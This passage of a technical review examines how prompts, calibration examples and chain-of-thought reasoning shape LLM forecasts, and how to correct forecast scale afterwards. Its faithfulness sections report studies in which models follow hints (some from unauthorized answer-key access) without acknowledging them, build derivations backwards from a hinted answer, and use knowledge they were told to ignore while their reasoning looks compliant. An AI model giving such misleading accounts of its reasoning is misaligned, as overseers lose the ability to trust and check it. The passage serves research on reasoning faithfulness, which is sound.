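- $R$ must include all the reasoning. If a model also reasons in a hidden section, swapping only the visible text leaves part of the text's effect in the direct part.
- The pasted text must be something the model could plausibly have written under that prompt. Reasoning that ignores the framework's steps looks odd after a prompt that demands them, and the oddity may itself change the number.

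The direct effect also includes any change in how the model uses the same written reasoning under a different prompt. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield and colleagues, 2026) studies this effect by holding a response fixed, changing the prompt, and comparing the probabilities of each next token. When the change was a suggestion added to the prompt, much of its influence ran through the model's internal representations of the question and of filler words. The decomposition counts all of this as direct.

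### Forcing an early answer

A researcher can force an answer by ending the reasoning at a chosen point and opening the answer field, so the next tokens have to be the answer. Forcing the answer before any reasoning, under both the framework and the control prompt, shows how the instruction affects the forecast without written reasoning. Mühlenbernd's prompt that listed steps but allowed only a number amounts to the same test in models without hidden reasoning.

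Cutting the reasoning off at later points shows when the forecast changes. If the clinic's forecast is 7 without reasoning, still 7 after the list of reasons, and 11 after a sentence saying that forgetting explains half of all missed appointments, that sentence probably caused the rise. A cut after the last sentence of reasoning should give the same forecast the model gives when it isn't interrupted. If it doesn't, the cutting itself is changing the forecast.

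Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, made such cuts to the reasoning of a 175-billion-parameter model from Anthropic. They collected 100 pieces of reasoning for each question in eight multiple-choice tasks, cut each piece off after each sentence in turn, and checked whether the model gave the same answer as with the complete text. The table shows four of the tasks. The influence score is 0 if every shortened version leads to the same answer as the full reasoning and rises towards 1 as more of them lead to a different one.

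| Task | Influence score | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 0.44 | 28% | 43% |
| Logic questions (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 42% | 43% |
| Text completion (HellaSwag) | 0.12 | 71% | 66% |
| Easy school science (ARC) | 0.02 | 96% | 96% |

The reasoning changed the final answer more than 60% of the time in algebra but less than 10% of the time in school science. In the logic questions, it often changed the answer but barely improved accuracy, and in text completion it lowered accuracy. A framework can likewise change a forecast a lot through the written reasoning without making it more accurate.

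Lanham and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with strings of dots, up to the length of the longest reasoning they had collected for the question. The dots didn't improve accuracy, so the gain in algebra came from the content of the reasoning and not from the extra computation that longer text allows.

More recent models show a similar dependence on the task. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) forced two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, to answer at points throughout their reasoning. They also had Gemini 2.5 Flash read the same unfinished reasoning and identify which answer, if any, it was heading toward. On MMLU-Redux, a broad test that mostly requires recall, forced answers usually matched the final answer from the start, long before Gemini could identify it from the text. On the graduate-level science questions of GPQA-Diamond, forced answers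 matched the final one much less often at first and improved gradually as the reasoning went on. The difference between the two tests was large in DeepSeek-R1 and smaller in GPT-OSS, whose final answers on GPQA-Diamond were also partly settled before the text showed them.

In the same study, forced answers from two smaller models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, matched the final answer less often in the second half of the reasoning than in the first. Classifiers that predicted the final answer from the models' internal states showed no such drop. Boppana and colleagues suspect that interrupting the reasoning puts the model in a situation unlike its training. If a forced forecast differs from the normal one, the cause may therefore be the interruption rather than the missing text.

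### A forecasting model that answers before it reasons

Forecasts resemble the recall questions in that the model may already have an estimate from its training, and the hard science questions in that nobody can look the answer up. In July 2026, Sarfati and colleagues tested forced answers on forecasts using their model Eternis-Forecaster 32B, which has 32 billion parameters and comes from a family trained specifically for forecasting. Each question required a short verbal answer, such as which court would hold a certain hearing, and the probability that the answer was right.

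In the forced condition, Sarfati and colleagues placed an empty reasoning section after the prompt and opened the answer field. They collected ten responses per question with reasoning and ten without, on a test set and on two sets of Al Jazeera questions that differed from the training data:

| Question set | Correlation between confidence with and without reasoning | Forced answer matches the most common reasoned answer |
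|---|---|---|
| Test set | 0.90 | 67% |
| Al Jazeera, late 2025 | 0.87 | 64% |
| Al Jazeera, early 2026 | 0.78 | 56% |

The model's average confidence on individual questions was also nearly the same with and without reasoning, so reasoning neither raised nor lowered its confidence overall. The correlations alone could not show this, because they don't detect a shift in scale. Some of the agreement may reflect difficulty, because a hard question gets a low probability whichever answer the model gives.

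Forced and reasoned answers matched 67% of the time, but this doesn't mean that reasoning changed the other third, because part of the disagreement is probably chance. When the team repeatedly sampled the 8-billion-parameter model of the same family with full reasoning, only 66% of the responses to a question agreed with the most common response at a low temperature, and 30% did at a high temperature.

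On the test set, reasoning raised accuracy by 1.9 percentage points, with a smaller gain on the Al Jazeera questions. It mainly concentrated probability on the answer that was already most likely, which happened on 67% of questions. When the forced answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it in 4% of cases and ended with the same wrong answer in 72%. The remaining quarter apparently ended with a different wrong answer or without a clear one, so reasoning changed wrong answers more often than it corrected them. The correct answer was usually missing from the model's list of candidates, which limited how much reasoning could help.

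Sarfati and colleagues then divided the test questions into three groups by how widely the forced answers were spread over the candidates. Reasoning raised accuracy from 54% to 56% in the group with the least spread, from 35% to 39% in the middle group and from 9% to 13% in the group with the most. They conclude that reasoning helps in the middle group and barely helps in the group with the most spread, but the gain was 4 points in both. With about 100 questions per group, differences this small are weak evidence of where reasoning is worth the extra computation.

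The experiment tested one specially trained model, on questions with short verbal answers rather than numbers such as effect sizes or prices. It also used a single type of prompt, so it did not compare frameworks or examples. Both conditions included the instruction to think step by step, so the comparison shows the effect of the written reasoning but not the direct effect of the instruction. If a forecast is mostly settled before the reasoning starts, a framework that changes it may do so mainly by affecting the answer directly. Requiring the model to answer before reasoning, under several frameworks, would test this.

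### Models that change their answers more often

How often reasoning changes a model's answer depends heavily on how the model was trained. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared answers before and after reasoning in eight open models, on multiple-choice questions that mostly involve common sense or analysis. Reasoning changed the first answer in 25% of cases in ordinary chat models and in 24% in models that had learned to reason by reinforcement learning, but a larger share of the changes in the reinforcement-learning models were corrections. In distilled models, which learn by imitating the output of a stronger reasoning model, reasoning changed 65% of first answers, and many of the changes corrected a mistake.

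Even when QwQ-32B, one of the reinforcement-learning models, kept the same final answer, the probability of that answer changed considerably during the reasoning. A multiple-choice test would not detect such a change, but a numerical forecast could go from 60% to 75%. Match rates for verbal answers, including those reported by Sarfati and colleagues, may therefore understate how much reasoning changes a numerical forecast.

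### Reading the number before the model writes it

Forcing an answer requires changing the text. The alternative is to read the forecast from the model's internal state, as Piskorz and colleagues did when they predicted a number's order of magnitude before Llama-2-7B had written the first digit. For series with values between −1 and 1, they predicted the model's average forecast with a mean squared error of 0.006, compared with 0.035 when the average of the series was used as the guess. They could also predict how much repeated forecasts would vary.

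The model continued lists of numbers without writing any reasoning, so these results show that the size of a number can be read before the model writes its first digit, but not whether it can be read before the model reasons. Researchers could test this by taking the same kind of reading after the prompt and again after every sentence of reasoning. The first reading would change if a framework acts on the forecast directly, and the later ones would change if it acts through the written reasoning.

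*When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) shows that changing the internal state of Qwen3-4B, a small model, can change the number it gives. The model normally chose 17. One edit to its state just before the answer produced 24, and another produced 27. A further edit, made while the model processed the first digit, turned the 27 into 24, so the second digit could still change after the model had written the 2. This test used only two prompts, and one of the edits was more than twice as large as the normal output of the component it changed, so ordinary prompts may never have a similar effect.

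A model may not use a value that can be detected in its internal state. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) examined word problems with the answer $a + b - c$, for which the model never writes the sum $a + b$. Traces of the sum were detectable in the internal state as the model wrote its answer. But transplanting the part of the state associated with the sum produced the expected new digit in the answer in only 1.7% of cases, compared with 90% for the part associated with the answer. Researchers who find an early estimate inside a forecasting model should likewise test whether changing it changes the forecast.

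### Pasting in other reasoning

Zaman and Srivastava did the same swap as in the decomposition, but with hints instead of frameworks. In one version, the prompt said that a Stanford professor favored a certain answer to a multiple-choice question. They measured how much the probability of that answer rose when they added only the hint, and when they added only the reasoning written under the hint. They included only cases where the hint had changed the answer and the reasoning never mentioned the hint.

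In three small models, the direct effect of the professor's hint and its effect through the written reasoning were often similar in size, though either could be larger depending on the model and dataset. When a line of metadata gave the answer away, the direct effect was generally larger. When black squares marked the right answers in the solved examples and the suggested answer in the question, the effect through the reasoning was generally larger. A feature of few-shot examples can therefore influence the answer through the reasoning, even if the reasoning never mentions it. Because the sample includes only cases where the hint worked, these results don't show how hints or frameworks affect answers on average.

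A prompt's direct effect on a forecast and its effect through the written reasoning can also have opposite signs. In Qwen3-32B, the reasoning written under the metadata hint lowered the probability of the hinted answer, while the hint itself could still raise it. If a framework raises a forecast by 4 points directly and lowers it by 3 through the reasoning, the user sees a rise of only 1 point and may conclude that the framework has little effect.

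Inserted text can have much larger effects. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three open models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and Albert Einstein was on nearly every list. They then began the model's reasoning with a one-sentence instruction to leave Einstein out, giving either a mild or an absurd reason. Across 50 such questions, the share of lists with the expected name fell by 56 to 93 percentage points.

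This is compatible with a forecasting model whose answers hardly depend on its reasoning, because the experiments measure different things. Hao and colleagues show how far reasoning can move an answer when someone writes an order into it, while Sarfati and colleagues show how far a model's own reasoning usually moves its answer. A model's own reasoning tends to support the answer it would have given anyway, so it can change the answer little even if it could change it a lot. A framework matters to the extent that it makes the model write something it otherwise wouldn't have.

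### Changing one number in the reasoning

The most precise test changes a single figure. Suppose a model reasons that 10% of similar schemes succeed and that good funding doubles the odds in this case. The odds rise from 1 to 9 to 2 to 9, which makes the forecast 18%. A researcher then changes the 10% to 40%, deletes everything after it except the statement about funding, and has the model answer. If the model uses the new figure fully, the odds are 4 to 3 and the forecast is 57%. With $o$ for the odds of each forecast, the share of the change that the model follows is

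$$\text{share} = \frac{\ln(o_{\text{observed}} / o_{\text{original}})}{\ln(o_{\text{expected}} / o_{\text{original}})}$$

An answer of 30% gives a share of 0.37, so the forecast only partly follows the base rate in the text. Changing an irrelevant figure, such as the year the scheme began, shows how much the forecast moves even when the edit shouldn't matter.

The clearest case of a model using its own intermediate numbers comes from arithmetic. Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, trained a small model to write out the steps of a multiplication, then replaced single numbers in those steps. When they changed a carried digit from 2 to 4 in 8493 × 7, the model wrote 59,471 instead of 59,451. The edit often had no effect when the model could take a shortcut, such as copying the other number when multiplying by 1.

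In larger tests, too, models depend less on the written reasoning when they can reach the answer another way. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) had 12 open models fill in an intermediate structure before giving a final answer, then edited the structure so that a different answer followed from it. In one task, which resembles a framework that ends in a number, the model marks the points in a chemistry answer as true or false and adds up their weights to get a grade. After an edit, models gave the grade that followed from the edited structure in 58% of cases on average, and Qwen3-32B did so in 86%. In another task, models predicted the output of a short computer program by tracing its steps. The answer from the largest model, Qwen3-235B, matched the trace 74% of the time before an edit but only 17% of the time after one, probably because the model could work out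 the result from the program itself.

Some of the grading failures occurred because the models added incorrectly, not because they ignored the text. When an external tool calculated the answer from the structure, most of the gap disappeared. The models also followed edits that introduced a mistake more reliably than edits that corrected one. An experiment with base rates should therefore test both replacing a realistic figure with an unrealistic one and the reverse.

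The effect of an edit depends heavily on whether the model may continue reasoning afterwards. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, inserted false facts, wrong steps and random characters into correct solutions by nine reasoning models and let the models continue. They usually still reached the right answer, often after expressions of doubt such as "wait" and sometimes with more than three times as much text. Such a model may notice and repair an edit, so an unchanged answer doesn't mean that it ignored the edit. Every model had already solved all of the problems, which made repairs easier. A forecasting model can't recalculate a base rate from the question, so it may notice a false one less often.

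Repetition causes a similar problem. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) found that changing or deleting a single step rarely mattered, because the model could recover the answer from the other steps. If the 10% appears three times in the reasoning, the experimenter has to change all three and delete any later statement of the old forecast.

Text edits may overstate how much the original computation relied on a step. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) gave Qwen3-4B chains of invented facts to look up one after another. Rewriting a step in the text changed the final answer to the predicted one in 88% of cases. Transplanting only the internal activity at that step, with the text unchanged, did so in 77%. A model that sees an altered word can react to the inconsistency as well as to the content.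 The text edit is still the more relevant measure for the decomposition, which concerns what the forecast would have been with different text.

### What hidden reasoning prevents

All of these interventions require access to the complete reasoning and the ability to make the model continue from an altered version. Hao and colleagues left out closed models because those models' reasoning isn't publicly accessible. With a closed model, an outsider can fill in only two of the four cells in the table, the forecast under the control prompt and the forecast under the framework. The other two cells combine one prompt with the reasoning from the other.

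The available substitutes for editing hidden reasoning are imperfect. Some developers let users turn reasoning off or limit it, which comes close to a forced answer, but the setting may change the model's behavior in other ways. Users can also have the model write its steps in the visible response and edit them there. But the hidden reasoning comes first and may already contain the forecast, in which case the edit tests only the last stage of the process.

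Pasting reasoning into the prompt isn't equivalent to putting it in the reasoning section either. When Hao and colleagues put the same hint in the user's message, the models treated it as a request from the user. They treated the omission as their own decision only when the hint was inside the reasoning section. The developers of closed models could run the full test themselves. Until they do, estimates for those models have to come from open models, in which reasoning has changed about a quarter to two thirds of answers, depending on the type of training.

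## Whether the written reasoning reports what moved the number

Someone who can read a model's reasoning but not edit it can still test whether it includes what influenced the forecast. They change one thing in the prompt, measure how much the forecast changes, and check whether the reasoning mentions what they changed. Suppose the clinic adds that its director expects reminders to raise attendance by 12 percentage points, and the model's forecast rises from 5 to 9. If the reasoning mentions forgetful patients but not the director's estimate, it omits something that moved the forecast.

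Studies usually report a disclosure rate:

$$\text{disclosure rate} = \frac{\text{influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the influence}}{\text{all influenced answers}}$$

Answers that the change didn't affect are left out, because the model has nothing to disclose about them.

### Patterns in few-shot examples

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they reordered the options in the few-shot examples so that the right answer was always (A). According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose (A) on new questions but never mentioned the pattern in their explanations. When the cues favored a wrong answer, the models wrote detailed arguments for it, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%.

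Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, tested newer models with three kinds of cue in the prompt's examples. The written reasoning of reasoning models acknowledged cultural references and specially marked answers somewhat more often than that of other models, but in both groups it rarely acknowledged that the right answer always came first.

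They suggest that models mention a cue more readily if relying on it seems reasonable. Their tests with images fit this explanation. Models telling waterbirds from land birds often acknowledged using the background of the picture. None acknowledged using gender to predict hair color, though many mentioned the person's gender. If the explanation is right, models should acknowledge using the outcomes in calibration examples more often than the order of the options, because those outcomes are legitimate evidence.

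### How often reasoning models disclose hints

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that, in these tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer, so length is not evidence that the reasoning reports everything that influenced the answer.

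Young extended the test to 12 open reasoning models and 498 questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each type of hint, which always favored the same wrong answer. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to that answer. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method first searched for telling phrases, such as a reference to what the professor believes, and passed only the remaining cases to a panel of three models.

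| Source of the hinted answer | Influenced answers | Disclosed, according to Claude | Disclosed, according to phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grading system | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unauthorized access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

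The 43-point gap for the professor's hint probably comes from what each method counts. The phrase search counts any mention of the professor as disclosure. Models nearly always mention the professor somewhere, but they often then present other reasons for the answer.

By Claude's judgments, the rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. GPT-OSS-120B reached 84.9% and Qwen3.5-27B 68.3%. Size explains little of this variation. For example, OLMo-3.1-32B-Think and QwQ-32B both have 32 billion parameters, but their rates were 81.0% and 56.3%.

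DeepSeek-R1 disclosed hints in 74.8% of cases in Young's study, almost twice the 39% in the earlier study. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. A disclosure rate is therefore specific to the model, the set of hints and the judge.

Chance may also explain some of the difference in disclosure rates between hints. With one run per prompt, an answer can switch to the hinted option by chance, in which case there is no influence for the reasoning to disclose. Young's sixth hint only moved the target answer to position (A), and the models switched to the target in 186 of nearly 6,000 runs. If chance produced that many switches under every hint, the disclosure rate among switches the hint caused would be about 50% instead of 35.5% for the earlier-answer hint, but only 84% instead of 79.4% for the unauthorized-access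 hint.

Users who see only the final response learn much less than these rates suggest. In a simpler keyword count, the models referred to the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning traces but only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. *The Silent Judge* (2025) found the same omission in short justifications. Language models comparing two responses preferred the one with a label such as "2025" to the one labeled "1950", but their justifications never mentioned the labels.

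Such justifications may not be part of how the model reached its answer. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) requires the model to give its choice before its reason. The few-shot examples in the forecasting study by Schoenegger and colleagues also put the number before the arguments.

### Influences the model has to infer

The hints in these studies state an answer outright, whereas calibration examples only imply a scale. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) compared explicit and implicit cues in 15 open models with 4 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters. Some prompts summarized a user's preference, such as a political leaning, in a few sentences, while others contained only raw material that revealed it, such as emails or browsing history.

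Among answers that followed the preference, all 15 models stated a decision to tailor the answer more often when they had the summary than when they had the raw material. The difference remained when the researchers compared summaries and raw material that models had rated about equally clear. Calibration examples, such as a list of trials with effects of 2 and 4 points, resemble the raw material, while a stated average, such as "Effects of this kind average 3 points", resembles the summary. Models may therefore disclose the influence of calibration examples less often than that of a stated average.

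Telling the models to disclose their sources didn't reliably help. Gema and colleagues added an instruction to name the source of every relevant piece of information and explain how it shaped the answer. Without this instruction, models were more likely to follow a preference without saying so when it came from a tool than from the user's message. With it, this gap narrowed in seven models and widened in four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because undisclosed influence from the user's message increased.

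### Removing one news article

Sarfati and colleagues tested whether a forecasting model's reasoning reflects the influence of the news articles in its prompt. They used Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a smaller relative of the model in their forced-answer test. The forecast was again the model's stated probability that its own short answer was right. They removed one article at a time from the prompts for 354 questions, which gave 1,303 comparisons, and averaged the probability over three runs per prompt.

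They measured the change in the reasoning by text similarity, the average of a score for shared words and one for shared character sequences:

$$\text{change in reasoning} = \text{sim}(\text{original}, \text{original}) - \text{sim}(\text{original}, \text{shortened})$$

The first term compares runs of the original prompt with each other, and the second compares them with runs of the shortened prompt. A positive value means that shortening the prompt changed the text more than rerunning it unchanged does.

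Changes in the forecast correlated only weakly with changes in the reasoning (rank correlation 0.215). The forecast moved by more than 5 percentage points in 460 comparisons, and in 107 of these (23%) the reasoning changed no more than it normally does between runs.

The 23% is a rough estimate because both measurements are noisy. If the stated probability varies between runs with a standard deviation of 6.5 points, two averages of three runs will differ by more than 5 points about 35% of the time, even if the article has no influence. Sarfati and colleagues observed the same share, so the article may have had no influence in some of the 107 cases. The test also misses some cases, because reasoning that the removal didn't affect would still score above zero about half the time by chance.

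Text similarity is also a crude measure of what the reasoning reports. If a model changes "this makes a conviction likely" to "this makes a conviction unlikely", the text stays almost the same but its meaning reverses. A model that summarizes the articles it is given will write a different text when one is removed, even if that article never affected its forecast. Removing an article could also change the model's answer from one court to another without changing the stated probability, because the probability refers to whatever answer the model gives.

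### Inserting an invented article

In a second experiment, Sarfati and colleagues had Claude Sonnet write one misleading article for each of 489 questions. Claude also judged whether the forecasting model cited the article in any of three runs. The counts below follow from their published percentages:

| | Mentioned the article | Never mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted the misleading evidence | 397 (81.2%) | 12 (2.5%) |
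| Resisted it | 72 (14.7%) | 8 (1.6%) |

The model was easy to mislead, but it usually cited the article that misled it. It adopted the evidence without mentioning it slightly more often in single runs (46 of 1,227 cases, or 3.8%).

However, a mention of the article is little evidence that it influenced the forecast. The model mentioned the article in 97% of the questions where it adopted the evidence and in 90% of those where it resisted it. It apparently discussed almost any article in the prompt, so a reader has to look at what the model wrote about the article.

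The 12 silent cases aren't directly comparable with the 107 from the removal experiment. The removal test required a measurable change in the whole text, while the insertion test required only one citation in three runs. The invented articles may also have been more prominent than a typical news report because Claude wrote them to mislead.

### Reading the change from internal activations

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. Sarfati and colleagues trained probes to predict whether the forecasting model's answer would turn out to be right, without changing the model itself. For these experiments, they used a probe on layer 20 of the network. If $X$ is a matrix with one row of activations per token, the probe's score is

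$$\text{score} = w^\top X^\top \text{softmax}(Xq) + b$$

Training sets $q$, which determines each token's weight, and $w$ and $b$, which turn the weighted average of the activations into a score. A higher score means the answer is more likely to be right.

Across all 1,792 removals and insertions, the sizes of the changes in the probe's estimate and in the stated forecast had a rank correlation of 0.565. The estimate and the forecast moved in the same direction in 83.6% of all cases, and in 78.5% of the 107 removals where the reasoning hardly changed. When the reasoning did not visibly change, the probe's estimate shifted by an average of 0.065, compared with 0.088 in other cases with nearly identical forecast shifts.

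The activations therefore contain information about the shift that the text-similarity score misses. But the correlation of 0.565 includes the insertions and the 0.215 doesn't, so the two aren't directly comparable. The probe also uses activations from the same runs that produced the forecasts. If a run is more confident by chance, the probe's estimate and the stated probability may both rise, whether or not the missing article mattered.

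Sarfati and colleagues trained the probe to recognize correct answers, not dishonest reasoning, although they call it a lie detector. The probe can show that the model's internal estimate moved with its stated one, but only comparing the prompts can show which article caused the change.

### Knowledge the model was told to ignore

Knowledge from training can also influence a forecast without appearing in the reasoning. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. 201 of the questions resolved before the earliest training cutoff among the models, and the other 276 resolved after the latest. They told the models to use only knowledge from before January 2023, so a model that followed this instruction should have lost its advantage on the older questions.

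The instruction removed only 48% of the gap in Brier scores between the two sets. When the models also had to reason step by step, more than 98% of their reasoning on the older questions did not refer to later events, but their forecasts still benefited from knowledge of those events. The remaining gap was larger for the three reasoning models (0.097) than for the other six (0.067), although the reasoning models' texts looked slightly more compliant.

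In one of these forecasts, a Gemini model gave a 4% chance of a lasting ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by January 2024. It cited past conflicts and suggested a starting point of 10% to 20%. Nothing in this argument breaks the rule. No ceasefire happened, and either knowledge of that outcome or ordinary reasoning about the war could explain why the forecast was so far below the starting point.

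The problem may be smaller than the gap between the two sets suggests. Events in 2025 are harder to predict from January 2023 than events later in 2023, so even a model that fully followed its instructions would probably do better on the older questions. Human forecasters did about equally well on both sets (0.232 and 0.243), but they made their forecasts soon after each question opened.

Comparing models on the same questions gives stronger evidence. On questions from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ran to about the end of that quarter, scored 0.136. GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September, did worse, scoring 0.204, even though it did slightly better than DeepSeek on events that neither model could know about.

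A prompt that tells a model to disregard an example could fail in the same way. The model may stop mentioning the example while its forecast still follows the example's value.

### What omissions and mentions prove

If a change in the prompt reliably moves the forecast but the reasoning never mentions it, the reasoning is an incomplete account of what moved the forecast. The reasoning can still play a role, because Zaman and Srivastava showed that part of a hint's influence can pass through reasoning that never mentions the hint.

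They also argue that a model may leave out a hint in one response and mention it in another. They sampled 128 responses per question and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ hint-following responses would acknowledge the hint. For Gemma 3 4B and the professor's hint, this chance was close to 90% with 16 responses. But a model that discloses the hint in only 13% of its responses would do as well, because

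$$1 - 0.87^{16} = 0.89$$

The result therefore shows that the model can mention the hint, but not that it usually does. In the three small models tested, more responses made little difference when the hint was in the metadata or in marked examples.

Automatic judges make these counts less certain. In the same study, the judge's labels matched human labels 80% of the time, but only 36% of the responses it classified as disclosing the hint did so, and it found only 31% of the true disclosures. Overall agreement can be high when most responses disclose nothing, so researchers should also check how well a judge identifies disclosures.

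Mentioning the anchor doesn't prove that it influenced the answer either, and its influence can even be weaker when models mention it. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) told models to restate every number in the prompt before answering, which made them mention the anchor every time. This lowered anchoring on all five test questions, although the result narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057).

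Written reasoning can also present a calculation that the model built to reach a number it already had. Barez and colleagues describe a model that was given a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation with an intermediate value of 0.8, and an analysis of its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the hint to get 0.8. A forecasting model could likewise start from the calibration examples' average of 3 points and choose a share of forgetful patients and a success rate for reminders that multiply to 3, and the result would look like an independent estimate.

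Researchers have found some omissions without planting a cue. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. Models sometimes answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. The likely cause, a general tendency towards yes or no, didn't appear in the arguments. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) finds further cases by systematically changing ordinary prompts, including some in which the reasoning omits important parts of the decision.

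### Rescaling the outcomes of calibration examples

A researcher applies the test to calibration examples by changing the size of the outcomes in them. The control arm with doubled outcomes already provides the necessary forecasts, so the researcher only has to save and read the reasoning.

The model sees only one version of the examples, so it can't report that someone doubled the numbers. It can only acknowledge that their size affected its estimate, for instance by writing "The two trials found effects of 4 and 8 points, so I expect about 6." A reader who doesn't know which version the model saw can sort the responses with the three categories that Balasubramanian and colleagues used for other cues: the model relies on the cue, mentions but discards it, or doesn't mention it. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

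| Treatment of the example outcomes | Share of responses | Mean forecast, original outcomes | Mean forecast, doubled outcomes | Response to doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on them | 50% | 3.5 | 6.5 | 0.89 |
| Discards them | 20% | 4.0 | 6.5 | 0.70 |
| Doesn't mention them | 30% | 3.5 | 6.0 | 0.78 |

The last column uses the same measure as the doubled-outcomes arm, where 1 means the forecast doubles too. The forecasts follow the examples almost as closely when the reasoning discards or omits them, so the reasoning in half of the responses is misleading about what moved the forecast. If the value in the last row were near 0, an omission would be good evidence that the examples hadn't mattered.

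The comparison works only if the three shares are similar for both versions. Doubled outcomes may look implausible, and if the model discards them more often for that reason, the groups will contain different kinds of questions.

It is unclear whether anyone has run this test on numerical forecasts. Balasubramanian and colleagues came close, but they varied the content, marking and position of answers in the examples, not the size of numbers. Zaman and Srivastava tested examples containing black squares, and the small models almost never mentioned the squares when the squares changed their answers. Ma and colleagues did change numerical outcomes in the examples, but they mostly had the models answer without extended reasoning, so there is little text to check for an acknowledgement.

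## Correcting the scale after the forecast

Suppose the clinic has the results of 60 finished reminder trials. It can put some of them in the prompt as calibration examples, or it can keep them out, have the model predict each one, and use the errors to correct later forecasts.

Examples in the prompt can teach the model how effects depend on circumstances. In the study by Ma and colleagues, five examples improved predictions far more than any linear rescaling could have. But the influence of examples is hard to predict and varies with their order. A correction made after the forecast applies the same known formula to every forecast, but it can only stretch, shrink or shift the model's numbers.

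### Linear correction of magnitudes

For effect sizes and quantities, the clinic first has the model predict the finished trials, with exactly the prompt it will use later. It then fits a straight line to the measured outcomes $y$ as a function of the predictions $\hat{y}$, and puts each new forecast through that line:

$$\hat{y}' = a + b\,\hat{y}, \qquad b = \frac{\text{Cov}(\hat{y}, y)}{\text{Var}(\hat{y})}, \qquad a = \bar{y} - b\,\bar{\hat{y}}$$

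In five example trials, the predicted effects are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 percentage points and the measured effects are 2, 1, 4, 3 and 5. Regressing measured effects on predicted effects gives a slope $b$ of 0.4 and an intercept $a$ of 0.6, so the clinic's forecast of 11 with the stepwise framework becomes 5. Regressing predicted effects on measured effects and then solving for the measured effect would give 6.1, which is too high because extreme predictions are partly due to error.

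The corrected predictions for the five trials are 1.4, 2.2, 3.0, 3.8 and 4.6. The correction reduces the mean squared error from 12.6 to 0.7, but the first two trials are still in the wrong order and the rank correlation remains 0.8, because any positive slope leaves the ranking unchanged. A slope near zero moves all forecasts close to the average outcome, which is appropriate if the predictions carry almost no information.

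Fitting a separate correction for each prompt also removes differences in scale between prompts. If a framework doubles every prediction, the fitted slope is half as large and the corrected forecasts match those from the control prompt. After correction, a framework or an example is worth including only if it improves the order of the forecasts or their relation to the outcomes.

### Logistic and isotonic correction of probabilities

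A straight line can push a probability below 0% or above 100%. Platt scaling avoids this by working with log odds, where $\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$:

$$\text{logit}(p') = a + b\,\text{logit}(p)$$

In terms of odds, the correction raises the original odds to the power $b$ and multiplies them by $e^a$. With $a = 0$ and $b = 0.5$, a forecast of 90%, or odds of 9, becomes odds of 3, or 75%. A slope above 1 has the opposite effect:

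| Original forecast | Slope 0.5 | Slope √3 (about 1.73) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 2% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 55% | 67% |
| 90% | 75% | 98% |

The intercept $a$ moves every forecast in the same direction. An intercept of −0.69 halves the odds, so 50% becomes 33%. Logistic regression on resolved questions finds the values of $a$ and $b$ that make the observed outcomes most probable. Temperature scaling is simpler and keeps $a$ at zero. Forecasts of exactly 0% or 100% have infinite log odds, so users have to move them slightly towards 50% first.

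Isotonic regression can fit any relationship in which the corrected probability never falls as the original forecast rises. Suppose a model gives forecasts of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% equally often, and the events happen 10%, 40%, 30% and 70% of the time. The second and third frequencies are in the wrong order, so the method replaces both with their average. Forecasts of 40% and 60% both become 35%, while 20% becomes 10% and 80% becomes 70%. The method never reverses the order of two forecasts, but it can make them equal. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) notes that isotonic regression can correct errors that don't fit a logistic curve, but with more variance.

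### Estimating the bias without solved cases

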